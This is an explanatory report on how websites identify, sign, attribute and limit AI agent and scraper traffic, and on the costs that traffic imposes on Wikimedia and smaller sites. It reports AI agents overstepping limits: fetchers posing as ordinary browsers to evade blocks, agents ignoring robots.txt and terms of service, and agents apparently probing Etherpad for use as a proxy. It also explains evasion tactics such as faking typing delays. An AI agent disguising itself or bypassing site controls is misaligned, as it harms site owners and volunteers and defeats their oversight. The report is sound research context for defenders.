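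Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, tested whether the programs that fetch pages for chatbots identify themselves by the names their companies publish. They set up 20 websites about invented people and businesses, each with ten blanks. Whenever a visitor arrived with a new combination of user-agent string and network, the server filled the blanks with values unique to that visitor. One visitor might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. After two months the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered that Alice came from Los Angeles, it had received the second visitor's copy, regardless of the user-agent string that visitor had sent.

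A chatbot could also guess a value by luck, so the researchers ignored any link that rested on a single value. Each value came from a pool of at least 1,000, so they put the chance of two accidental matches with one particular visitor at about one in a million. Sites averaged 592 different visitors, so the chance that two guesses match the same visitor is nearer one in 1,700, which is still small.

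Eighteen of the chatbots returned text that the researchers could trace. Six of them (ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen, Reka and Solar) returned text that the server had given to visitors labelled as ordinary browsers. Kimi's answers led back to eight such labels, including the note-taking program Obsidian and the Windows version of WeChat. The researchers infer that its fetcher switches between them, possibly to avoid detection.

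The study does not establish who ran these fetchers. A chatbot company might buy pages from a supplier, and a fetcher built on Chrome could send Chrome's label without anyone intending to disguise it, though that would not easily explain Kimi's collection of labels. Ten of the 18 chatbots also returned text served to search engines' crawlers, and the network data suggested that those crawlers were genuine. A site owner who blocks every AI crawler by name may therefore still be supplying text to chatbots through Google.

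Blocking was also of little use once a fetcher had visited a site. The researchers took ten of the sites offline and used robots.txt to ask all bots to stay away from the other ten. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning text from both groups, presumably because they or a search engine had stored it.

Agents that browse on a customer's behalf also get past name-based blocking. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots on their test site and sent seven agents to it. The controls fully blocked only Meta's Manus, which had probably identified itself, since Cloudflare lists it as a verified bot. They also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but those companies' agents were running on the researchers' computers and finished their tasks. The researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid products.

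### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

A fingerprint here is a combination of traits that sets one visitor apart without its cooperation. Wang and colleagues recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, and 50 features of how the visitor typed, scrolled and moved the pointer. Besides Manus, they tested OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made about 1,000 runs, and 56 students did the same tasks.

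The browser features often failed to tell agents apart. On a Mac, Atlas, Claude and Browser Use had the same fingerprint, because it mostly reflected the computer they ran on. Their behaviour differed much more. The students moved the pointer along continuous paths, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to where it clicked. Manus left about 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes and Skyvern about 9.5, both far quicker than any person. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted their text, and ChatGPT Agent used the Windows shortcut even when its browser reported that it was on a Mac.

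*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) added traits that a server can observe without running any code in the visitor's browser. These were the gaps between requests, the way each visitor set up its encrypted connection, and the headers, which are lines of information sent with a request. The connection setup is useful because software must list the encryption methods it supports before it can load a page, and these lists vary. In 89 per cent of its requests, for example, Browser Use sent combinations of headers that no real browser would produce.

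Researchers ran six agents 30 times each through seven short pages. The agents were AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and the computer-use agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compared the agents with 30 people and three conventional crawlers.

Both teams trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify types of visitor. They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall. For Skyvern, precision is the share of visits labelled "Skyvern" that were Skyvern, and recall is the share of Skyvern's visits that the classifier found. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 60 per cent give 0.72. The table shows the average F1 over all types of visitor.

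| Traits used | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Browser properties | 0.82 | not tested separately |
| Timing of requests | not tested | 0.85 |
| Encrypted connection | not tested | 0.74 |
| Request headers | not tested | 0.79 |
| Typing, scrolling and pointer | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| All traits together | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The averages include some complete failures. Kang and colleagues' classifier never correctly identified Gemini, whose traffic was almost identical to that of Claude and ChatGPT, from the connection alone or the headers alone.

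### How far the perfect scores carry over

The perfect scores come from easy tests, in which the classifier had been trained on the same agents doing the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a task left out of its training, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 for behaviour alone, but stayed between 0.93 and 0.97 with browser properties included. Neither classifier had a category for agents outside its training data, so it would have to mislabel a new one.

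Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of their data for testing, which comes to only about 109 human sessions. Even if the classifier made no errors on those sessions, its true error rate for people could be nearly 3 per cent. Suppose a site gets 10,000 visits a day from people and 100 from agents, and blocks whatever the classifier flags. At that error rate, it would turn away about 275 people to stop 100 agents. People who use a phone or navigate by keyboard produce no pointer trail, so they would be more likely than others to be blocked.

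Kang and colleagues had their volunteers use a researcher's laptop to protect the volunteers' privacy, so when their classifier recognised people by connection or headers, it may partly have been recognising that laptop. When they reran the test without the features most likely to identify a particular machine, the score for recognising people by their connection fell from 0.97 to 0.84, but the score based on headers barely changed.

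Detection can also be too slow. Wang and colleagues' classifier needed about three minutes to reach its best score using only behaviour, by which time most agents had finished. With browser properties, it needed about one minute. Kang and colleagues' combined score passed 0.6 after three requests. A score of 0.6 is too low for blocking anyone but might justify a closer look.

A site cannot recognise an agent by its behaviour when the agent writes to the site without using the page as a person would. The agents on DseWiki could post through ordinary page requests, which involve no typing or clicking. The crawlers that Kang and colleagues tested also left no behavioural data, because they never ran the script that records it, but their headers alone identified them every time.

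### How quickly fingerprints go stale

Neither team tested its classifier on later versions of the same agents, so nobody can say how long a fingerprint lasts. There are signs that it may not be long. The request that Willison logged in August 2025 included a header stating the visitor's preferred language. OpenAI's agent in the study by Kang and colleagues never sent that header, which helped mark it as automated. The two products differ, but a rule based on the newer one would have missed the older one.

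Some of an agent's traits can change without a new version of the agent. Claude normally filled in text boxes directly, but it switched to keystrokes when Wang and colleagues told all the agents to type instead of pasting. An operator could therefore change that part of the fingerprint with one sentence in the prompt. A number in Skyvern's public source code sets its typing speed, and anyone running Skyvern can replace that number with an irregular, human-looking delay.

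Kang and colleagues expect the encrypted connection to be the hardest trait to fake, because faking it means modifying the browser's own encryption software. They have not tested this against an operator who tries to do so. One of their clearest connection traits, the order in which agents listed encryption methods, probably depended on the computer rather than the agent, so moving the agent to another machine could change it by accident.

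Fingerprinting also reduces people's privacy, because a site has to record how every visitor types and moves to find the agents. Kang and colleagues cite research on 150,000 people in which such data removed 78 to 85 per cent of a user's anonymity within the first minute of a session.

### Signing a request, step by step

An agent whose operator wants sites to recognise it can sign its requests instead. A private key creates the signatures, and a matching public key can check them but not create them. The headers that Willison logged from ChatGPT agent show how this works.

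1. OpenAI keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed location on chatgpt.com.
2. Before sending a request, the agent's software writes out the parts it will sign. In Willison's log these were the name of his site, the method, the path of the page and the claim to come from chatgpt.com. It added the time, an expiry time exactly one hour later, a random value and an identifier for the key.
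3. The software computes a signature from this text with the private key, and sends the signature and the list of signed parts in extra headers.
4. The site reads the claim to come from chatgpt.com, fetches the key file from there or uses a stored copy, and picks out the key with the right identifier.
5. The site writes out the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it with the public key. If somebody altered the path on the way, or signed with another key, the check fails.

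The user-agent string still described an ordinary Chrome browser, but Willison called the signature a "rock-solid" way to identify the agent's traffic.

The check is only that reliable if the site looks up the key under the address the visitor claims. Suppose an attacker has visited before under its own name, so the site has already stored its public key. If the site searches its stored keys by identifier alone, the attacker can sign with its own key, claim to come from chatgpt.com, and pass. Meunier and Major warn that the impersonated company could neither detect nor stop this, because the site never asks it for a key.

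### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at the stated address signed the listed parts of the request. For ChatGPT agent, the key holder is OpenAI's service. The signature doesn't show which customer set the task, so the site can identify what this report calls the developer, but not the operator.

Meunier and Major state that a signature does not show that an agent is benign or has permission for what it asks. If an agent follows a hostile instruction hidden in a web page, its requests still carry valid signatures. Meunier and Major also note that an operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again at another, because they designed the system for honest operators that want recognition.

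Under the draft, an agent may sign little more than the site's name. Anyone who obtains such a signature can reuse it on any page of that site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. ChatGPT agent's signature also covered the request method and path, and it lasted an hour.

Neither version covers the text that an agent submits. If an agent posted a forum reply this way, the signature would tie the key holder to a request to post on that page, but not to the words. The agent can also sign a digest, a short code computed from the text, which a site owner would want in a dispute over what the agent wrote. The draft does not require a digest, partly because most automated requests only fetch content.

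Most requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major say that a site cannot tell from this whether the sender is a person. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern among the agents that do not sign. OpenAI, which makes Atlas, does sign requests from its ChatGPT Agent.

Researchers traced the DseWiki agents in 2026 without the help of signatures, although OpenAI had been signing ChatGPT agent's requests since at least the summer of 2025. The agents may not have signed their requests. If they did, the signatures may be lost, because ordinary server logs record the user-agent string but not the signature headers.

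### Web Bot Auth, and the objection to naming every bot

The general method of signing web requests has been a published standard since February 2024. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, then formed a working group called Web Bot Auth to adapt the method for automated visitors. According to the IETF's *WG Action*, the group aims to let these visitors prove which company or product they belong to.

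At the group's November 2025 meeting in Montréal, several engineers asked what problem signatures were meant to solve. The chairs dropped the detailed proposals to discuss that, and acknowledged that many in the room disagreed with the group's charter (IETF, 2025). On 1 September 2026 the group adopted the proposal by Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, as its own draft. The draft is not final, and its details have changed since OpenAI began signing. The header that Willison logged is in an older format, which sites may still accept but new signers may not use.

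In Montréal, Eric Rescorla said anonymous browsing was good and he did not want to kill it. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot run by Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices or block it. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* makes the same case for journalists, researchers who look for discrimination, and the Internet Archive.

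Signing is voluntary, so in principle Consumer Reports could choose not to sign. Meunier and Major write that their draft gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently. But sites are free to do so, and a site that gets enough unwanted traffic has a reason to slow all unsigned requests.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative that hides which bot is calling. A bot registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks it against a published policy, for instance that its operator is a registered company or has paid 100 dollars. When the bot first contacts a site, it proves mathematically that it holds an endorsement from that anchor, without revealing which endorsement. It then receives a credential for a limited number of requests. The site learns that some approved bot is calling and can cap its use, but cannot link the bot's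 visits through the credential.

*Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) collects the reasons sites and bot operators want identification. The anonymous system serves some of them, such as limiting heavy traffic, but the paper describing it acknowledges that it cannot provide a block list of named bots or an audit of what one bot did.

Its protection also depends on how freely anchors give out endorsements. Suppose a wiki allows 20 edits a day per credential. An operator with one credential could make 140 edits a week, while an operator with a credential for each of the 3,700 names used on DseWiki could make 518,000. DseWiki received 13,000 edits in its worst week.

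The working group is still considering the idea. Its July 2026 agenda allotted 40 minutes each to the signature draft and the anonymous system (IETF, 2026).

### Who would decide which agents to trust?

Gillmor also worried in Montréal that if sites and evasive bots keep fighting anyway, signatures will mainly provide "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper thought commercial companies would be fine and that the group should focus on well-meaning independents with little money. Mark Nottingham, who supported the work, accepted that reputations built over time could concentrate power in a few bots.

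Earlier in the meeting, Meunier had said he also wanted bots to have fair access to the web. The draft partly reflects this, since it has no central register. Anyone who controls a web address can publish a key there without asking permission or making a prior arrangement with the sites they visit. Each site then decides how much to trust the address.

This addresses the worry about who may sign, but not about which agents sites will admit. A volunteer like the moderator of DseWiki has no time to assess hundreds of unfamiliar addresses, and would probably use a list from whichever company already filters the site's traffic. For many sites that company is Cloudflare, which helped to write the draft, keeps a directory of verified bots and sells the filtering. An independent researcher's agent could sign every request correctly and still not be on any list.

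Cloudflare's proposed safeguard for any such system, summarised in sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), is that anyone anywhere should be able to build their own device or browser, run any operating system and still reach the web. If a method prevents this, "we should stop". The principle is a good test of who can take part, but Cloudflare would be applying it to its own business.

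*Keeping the Web Open and Private in the Bot Era* proposes letting any site vouch for visitors while other sites choose whose word to accept. That would spread the power more widely, but a practical limit that Rescorla and Barnes describe for their anchors applies here too. Bots need a small number of credentials that work nearly everywhere, and the simplest way to provide them is to have few anchors. They suggest that a large company serving many websites could itself be an anchor. It could then refuse to endorse a particular bot before the bot reached any site, so anonymity would not protect the bot.

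## What does agent traffic cost the sites that receive it?

A site that can't recognise an agent serves its requests like anyone else's, so the site owner pays for them whether or not they were welcome. The Wikimedia Foundation has published one of the fullest accounts of this. In a statement on 5 October 2026, Selena Deckelmann described what the Foundation found when it checked its sites for the OpenAI agents that others had found on theirs. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that the Foundation also drew on research by METR, Transluce and a group called Ruby Hack. The Foundation writes throughout that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents, and it does not give its evidence for each finding.

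### Test edits, a citation tool and a notepad

Most of the edits the Wikimedia Foundation found were sandbox tests, which general readers don't normally see. The foundation calls the few changes to a citation tool "potentially malicious" because it believes the agents meant to use the tool as a proxy.

Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, links to a list of the edits that the Foundation released, so anyone can check each one. Greig calls the edits unpublished, which is not quite what the Foundation said. A wiki saves sandbox edits like any others, and a volunteer may still have to review and remove them.

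Agents tried and failed to break into Etherpad, the Foundation's note-taking tool, and to use it as a proxy. Other agents, "also likely" OpenAI's, used it to take notes on their tasks. The Foundation found no evidence that agents had coordinated through its systems or compromised any data.

The traffic was a bigger problem than the edits. It included millions of API requests, hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, and millions of crawled pages, mainly from Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons. The Foundation says this traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage" of the query service in May. It gives no exact totals or dates for the traffic, so outsiders can't work out how heavy it was at any given moment.

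OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company appreciated the findings and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to Mint's *OpenAI bots made millions of Wikipedia requests, may have contributed to outage*. He said OpenAI's own review had not yet verified whether its agents were directly responsible for the outage. Neither organisation has said that the agents caused it.

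### The outage in May

The query service can answer requests that an ordinary search box can't, such as listing every bridge in Portugal with the year it opened. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the engineers' working record, describes "aggressive scrapers" reaching the service on 7 May. The database slowed, and queries from many users timed out.

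The overload then caused the query service's answers to go out of date. The service refuses requests when it is too busy, and it began refusing those from the Foundation's own program for copying new Wikidata edits into the query database. Wikidata slows requests to its main site when the query service falls too far behind, so the overload affected Wikidata too.

The outage lasted about 94 hours and 40 minutes, according to Novaknown, which draws on the Foundation's later incident report. At its worst, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers were answering from data more than 20 hours old.

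On Friday 8 May the engineers limited the heaviest users they could find, but the outage continued through the weekend. They had identified these users from a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites, and had missed a scraper. On Monday they found the scraper in the query service's own logs and restricted it, and the timeouts fell back to their usual level.

The engineers did not explain the miss, but counting requests is a poor way to find heavy queries. If one scraper sent 2,000 very demanding queries a day and another program sent 200,000 trivial ones, the sample would contain about 16 requests from the scraper and about 1,560 from the other program. An engineer looking for the busiest visitor would pick the wrong one.

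According to Novaknown, the incident report does not name OpenAI. OpenAI's agents were active at the time. A study of urlquery found thousands of their requests from mid-April, and the agents began uploading to RubyGems on the day the outage ended. This shows only that they could have been involved, and other scrapers were active too.

Whether the agents' queries mattered depends on how close together they arrived. If the service received 300,000 of them during the outage, they arrived at nearly one a second. If each took ten seconds to answer, about nine would have been running at any moment. Spread over six months, the same 300,000 queries would have arrived about 52 seconds apart and barely affected the service. The Foundation could probably settle this from its logs, since it has already identified the queries it attributes to OpenAI.

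The service was also easy to overload. Wikimedia Foundation's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) describes a spike that lasted more than two hours at both main data centres, during which engineers' usual tools showed no blatantly abusive traffic. Novaknown reports that the service runs on Blazegraph, database software that its makers abandoned in 2018, and that scrapers took the service down completely in January 2026. A sturdier database might have coped with the traffic that arrived in May.

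### Why some requests cost far more than others

Wikimedia has two main data centres and five smaller ones around the world that hold cached copies of pages. When someone opens an article that nobody in their region has read recently, the request goes to a main data centre, which sends back the page, and the regional centre keeps a copy. Later readers in that region get the copy, which costs Wikimedia very little.

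Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, explain that people tend to read about the same subjects, while bots read in bulk and open pages that few people visit. A bot reading a thousand obscure articles may cause a thousand requests to the main data centre, whereas a thousand people reading one popular article may cause only one.

People can cause expensive traffic too. Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* gives the example of the announcement of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, when readers rushed to an article that editors were constantly changing, and each change made the stored copies out of date.

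Database queries rarely benefit from a cache, because few people send exactly the same query. The server has to compute nearly every answer from scratch, and the amount of computation depends on how much data it must search.

Mueller and colleagues estimated that bots accounted for about 35 per cent of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. If that traffic is also counted in page views, a bot's page view was at least three times as likely to be expensive as a person's.

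| Visitor | Page views | Expensive views | Chance that a view is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 350 | 65 | 18.6% |
| Everyone else | 650 | 35 | 5.4% |

A bot's view is then about 3.4 times as likely to be expensive as a human's. This ratio doesn't depend on how many views in every 1,000 are expensive, because that number cancels out.

The calculation counts all the other traffic as human. If undetected bots raised the true bot share of page views to 45 per cent, and their share of the expensive traffic stayed at 65 per cent, the ratio would fall to about 2.3. But the 65 per cent is a minimum. If bots made 75 per cent of the expensive traffic and 35 per cent of page views, the ratio would rise to about 5.6. The calculation also treats both percentages as shares of the same kind of request, but the expensive traffic may include requests that Wikimedia does not count as page views.

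The engineers began to suspect bots when they noticed that only a fraction of the expensive traffic ran JavaScript, which browsers normally run when they open a page. An agent that controls a real browser also runs JavaScript, so this test would tend to count it as a person.

### Servers and bandwidth

Mueller and colleagues reported that the bandwidth Wikimedia used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of programs collecting images for AI models. In the October 2026 statement, the Foundation gave 50 per cent as the growth in its total bandwidth, but the original figure covered only images, video and similar files.

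The extra traffic left less room for sudden surges. After Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many people streamed a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan from Wikimedia's servers that its normal network traffic doubled. The surge filled some of its internet connections for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users. Wikimedia's engineers say the site should have handled it easily.

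Computing time can be a bigger problem than bandwidth. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) reports measurements of the load that scrapers put on git.kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux kernel and which Ryabitsev helps to run. Each commit, or recorded change to the code, has its own web page, which the server has to build on request. The main project has about 1.48 million commits, and the site hosts about 922 near-identical copies of it, so there are nearly 1.4 billion page addresses, most of which lead to duplicates.

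The site's servers use more processor time to build commit pages for scrapers than for all legitimate use, and 14 processor cores do only this work. HCC's *AI-crawlers belasten Linux-infrastructuur*, a Dutch summary, says the site has about 90 cores and gets about 6 million requests for these pages a day, of which Ryabitsev thinks about 2 per cent are legitimate. Dividing 14 cores' daily processor time by 6 million requests gives about 0.2 seconds per request. HCC also reports that the site's defences stop about two-thirds of requests. If the 6 million includes those, each page the servers build takes about 0.6 seconds.

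Anyone can download the project's whole history with a single command, so the scrapers are making the site do a lot of unnecessary work. The processor use was measured, but Ryabitsev's belief that the scrapers are collecting training data for AI models is an inference from what they request.

People who run smaller sites report similar pressure. OSnews' *The day I logged 1 in every 2000 public IPv4* quotes lux, who runs a code server and a few other services for friends. In 24 hours, lux counted more than 5 million requests from 2,040,670 different addresses. That is about 58 requests a second, but only two or three per address, so a rate limit on each address would have stopped almost none of them. Lux blames AI companies, but the addresses don't show who sent the requests.

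In OSnews' *“AI” tools shit where they eat*, the operator of Weird Gloop, which hosts the Minecraft wiki and other large video-game wikis, estimates that without constant countermeasures, bots would use about ten times as much computing power as everything else combined, or about 91 per cent of the total. Weird Gloop has not had to pay for that much computing.

None of these sources gives a figure for what the traffic costs Wikimedia. The Foundation says only that it is "already paying" for the increased activity. Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, argue that Wikipedia's donors have been subsidising the training of commercial AI models. Donors probably do bear much of the cost, because the Foundation relies largely on donations, but the 2025 traffic figures that Khattar and Kostakis use as evidence don't show how much was spent. Novaknown's headline about a bill that donors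 are paying goes further and attributes the bill to OpenAI's agents in particular.

### Outages and lost visitors

Overload can slow a site for its visitors even when the owner's bill stays the same. Users of the robotics wiki wiki.ros.org normally waited 2 to 10 seconds for a page, according to *Wiki.ros.org now even slower in Europe*, but one of them then measured 83 seconds. An administrator found in the logs that crawlers were requesting every "diff", a comparison between two versions of a page, one after another. A wiki with 1,000 pages and 50 versions of each would have 49,000 comparisons between neighbouring versions, and the server has to compute each one.

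According to an interview in The Scholarly Kitchen (2025) about online library and museum collections, swarms of bots slow servers down and eventually knock some offline. The outages usually last minutes or an hour or two, and then the swarms move on.

Hackaday's *How Film Industry Data Website The-Numbers.com Got Mauled By Bots* (2026) reports that the site was largely offline for a few months and that its owner, Bruce Nash, had to rebuild much of it. Scrapers first arrived in large numbers around 2024, with a bigger wave around December 2025. Nash could afford the interruption because the business earns its money by licensing data, but a site that depended on visitors for its income might have closed.

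A major source of that traffic was bots working for prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on future events. A program can check box-office figures every few seconds without a language model, so the case is weak evidence about AI agents, although Hackaday also mentions "agentic AI" tools.

Countermeasures can also shut people out. During the May outage, the Foundation's rate limits caught legitimate users, and engineers later lifted the limits. In January, according to Novaknown, a hasty block turned away someone whose program made only two requests an hour. RubyGems closed registration for four days in May because of the agents' uploads, so no new programmers could join. The closure is one of the clearest harms to people that outsiders can trace to OpenAI's agents.

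A site can also lose visitors when a chatbot gives them the answer first. Petrillo and Müller stress that Wikipedia finds its future editors and donors among its readers. Khattar and Kostakis say that AI companies have taken traffic away from Wikipedia, but don't measure the loss. An agent running an errand for a customer may well replace the customer's own visit. The OpenAI agents answering test questions probably didn't replace any visits, because no customer would otherwise have opened the page.

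### Staff, volunteers and investigators

Mueller and colleagues describe "constant disruption" for the engineers who keep Wikimedia's sites running, because they have to block overwhelming crawlers before readers notice. According to the record of the May outage, for example, engineers took servers out of service to let the machines catch up, restricted traffic, and searched the logs again after the weekend. One engineer had a simple patch that would have let the update program through, but didn't want to install it on a Friday without thinking through the side effects. Nobody has published the number of hours all this took.

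Weird Gloop says it has spent more and more time fighting bots over the past three years. It also guesses that bad scrapers caused about 95 per cent of server problems on wikis this year, though it doesn't have other wikis' records. Grant Slater, a developer at OpenStreetMap, the volunteer-made map, is quoted in Naked Capitalism's *AI Chatbots Attacks May End the Internet as We Know It* (2026) as saying his project is "at constant war" with scrapers. He assumes the scrapers collect data for AI models. His description is good evidence of the work scrapers cause, but not of who runs them.

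Volunteers do much of this work, so the hours the DseWiki moderator spent deleting pages and Wikipedia editors spend checking suspect edits would not appear in any financial accounts.

Finding out what agents did is a separate cost. The Wikimedia Foundation complained of "the difficulty and effort" of investigating and attributing the activity but did not give a number of hours. OpenAI says its own investigation, a review of 50 petabytes of its records, costs more than 500,000 dollars a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

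A website's logs are far smaller than OpenAI's records, so site owners won't face anything like that bill, but many of them have to check their own systems separately. Novaknown reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unintended agent activity by 26 September. If each spent two working days checking, that would be more than 200 days, or most of a year's work for one person. Organisations that OpenAI hasn't notified may also need to check, as Wikimedia did.

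### How much of the burden comes from agents?

None of the 2025 figures can be attributed to agents. Mueller and colleagues counted bots of every kind and attributed most of the growth to programs collecting training data. Git.kernel.org and lux's server also received far more traffic than anyone has traced to agents at a single site. In one day, OpenAI's agents sent 200,000 requests through a Portuguese archive to the US Department of Education, which noticed no effect. That is about a thirtieth of the requests git.kernel.org receives daily.

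Agents probably made up a tiny share of Wikimedia's page views. The Foundation says its sites get up to 15 billion a month. If the "millions" of pages agents crawled meant 5 million, all opened in a single month, they would be about 0.03 per cent of that total. Agents could have made up more of the expensive traffic, because they mainly crawled Commons and Wikidata, where many pages have few readers. Their share was probably highest at the query service, where every request needs computing, but the Foundation hasn't said how many queries the service normally handles.

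Crawling for training data and agents' own traffic also have different causes. A company that wants all of Wikipedia's text can download it in bulk instead of requesting millions of pages. But in April 2025, a Wikipedia editor called HaeB pointed out in a comment under the article by Mueller and colleagues that nobody had offered a public bulk download of Commons media files for more than a decade. The Foundation's rules at the time limited bots to 25 megabits a second when fetching these files. Even if the 144 million files averaged only one megabyte each, a bot that followed the rule would need about a year and a half to download them all.

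Mueller replied that a download might help researchers and developers, but that companies also scrape material already available in bulk because they want one tool that works on every site. A bulk download would be less useful to an agent that needs a single figure. In that case, the waste comes from many agents looking for the same figure at once.

Site owners often can't tell the two kinds of traffic apart in their logs. An agent that can write code can also write and run a small crawler, which sends a site the same steady stream of requests as a company collecting training data would. The agents that "crawled millions of pages," according to the Foundation, may have done something like this.

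Agents' requests can be a much greater burden when a person has to deal with the result. DseWiki received about 13,000 edits in its worst week, far fewer than the requests lux's server got in an hour. A server can handle that many edits easily, but a moderator who spent a minute checking each one would need about 217 hours, or more than five working weeks.

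## What can a site do to keep agents out, and what do the defences cost?

The DseWiki moderator's only defence was to delete pages after agents had posted them. Site owners can also act sooner by asking automated visitors to stay away, slowing them down, testing them, refusing them, or holding new posts until a person has read them. All of these defences take work, and most also shut out people and programs the owner would have welcomed.

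### Asking visitors to stay away

A robots.txt file takes a few minutes to write, but it keeps out only programs that read it and were built to obey it.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* by running four versions of the file for two weeks each on a busy site at Duke University. The first version barred bots from only a few pages, the second asked them to wait 30 seconds between requests, the third limited most of them to one folder, and the fourth told most of them to stay away entirely. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, including Google's. The table shows how much of the traffic followed each rule.

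| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds | Use one folder only | Stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

The 26 per cent is a share of requests, so it makes bots as a group look less obedient than they are. A bot that obeys a full ban fetches robots.txt and leaves, while one that ignores the ban may make thousands of requests. The 62 per cent makes bots look more obedient than they are, because many already left 30 seconds between requests before anyone asked them to, and the researchers counted a bot that made a single request as having waited.

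Headless browsers, which run without a visible window, are the closest match to agents in the table, and they almost completely ignored the full ban. The study could classify only bots that declared themselves, so its results don't cover agents that present themselves as ordinary browsers.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, got a more encouraging result for AI companies' own crawlers. Over six months, nine of these crawlers visited two test sites whose robots.txt files barred them, and seven obeyed. ByteDance's crawler read the file and crawled the sites anyway, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, came once without reading it. The researchers also found 23 separate crawlers behind third-party assistants in ChatGPT's app store, and 20 of them never fetched the file.

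A crawler that obeys robots.txt today may not obey it next year. ChatGPT-User obeyed the file when Liu and colleagues triggered it in November 2024, and under Duke's full ban in early 2025 it fetched nothing else. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports no requests for the file from ChatGPT-User between September and November 2026. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" because a person starts the request. In the same study, Anthropic's equivalent had fetched the file within the previous hour for 99.9 per cent of its page requests. The test sites allowed every visitor, so the study doesn't show how Anthropic's program responds to a ban.

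Agents given a task mostly don't look for a site's rules. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told six agents to scrape the front pages of 1,626 popular sites that forbid scraping. Five went ahead almost every time, and the sixth, built on Grok, stayed away from 11 per cent of the sites. When the researchers pasted each site's rules into the prompt, the agents built on GPT, Claude and Gemini stayed away from more than 70 per cent. These models are now several releases old. A site owner can't paste rules into an agent's prompt, so the developer or operator would have to supply them.

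Reading robots.txt would not have been enough, because on 1,024 of the 1,626 sites the ban appeared only in the terms of service. About 30 per cent of all the sites in the study had protection that stopped the researchers' program from reading those terms, so they had to open them by hand. An agent that tried to check the rules first could be blocked in the same way.

### Rate limits, step by step

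A rate limit doesn't depend on the visitor's cooperation. A common method is the token bucket, which works like this for a limit of one request a second per address:

1. The server keeps a counter, the "bucket", for each network address. It starts full, with 10 tokens in this example.
2. Tokens come back at a fixed rate, here one a second, until the bucket is full again.
3. When a request arrives, the server adds the tokens that have come back since the last one.
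4. If the bucket holds at least one token, the server removes one and sends the page.
5. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses, usually with the error code 429. It can add a Retry-After header that states how long to wait.

A bucket of size *b* that refills at *r* tokens a second holds, after *t* seconds, the smaller of *b* and (the number it started with + *rt*). An address can therefore make at most *b* + *rt* requests in *t* seconds, which is 70 in the first minute in this example. The bucket lets a person open several pages in quick succession, which a strict limit of one request a second would not allow.

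Suppose 1,000 agents each use a separate address and make one request every two seconds. Each is at half the limit, so the limiter blocks none of them, and the site receives 500 requests a second. If the server can handle only 100, the owner would have to cut the limit to one request every 10 seconds per address. That would slow down a person skimming search results, and a university whose students share one address would reach the new limit immediately.

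The owner can also apply the limit to something else. In the table below, people are sending another 20 requests a second from their own addresses.

| What the limit applies to | Agents' requests served each second | People's requests served each second |
|---|---|---|
| One request a second per address | 500 | 20, if the server survives |
| One request a second per account, with the agents sharing 20 accounts | 20 | 20, if everyone has an account |
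| 0.1 seconds of processor time a second per address, ordinary pages | 500 | 20, if the server survives |
| The same limit, heavy database queries | 100 | 20 |
| 100 requests a second for the whole site | 96 | 4 |

A limit per account works well as long as accounts are hard to get. If each agent can register its own account, the figure goes back to 500. A per-account limit also forces people to sign up before they can read.

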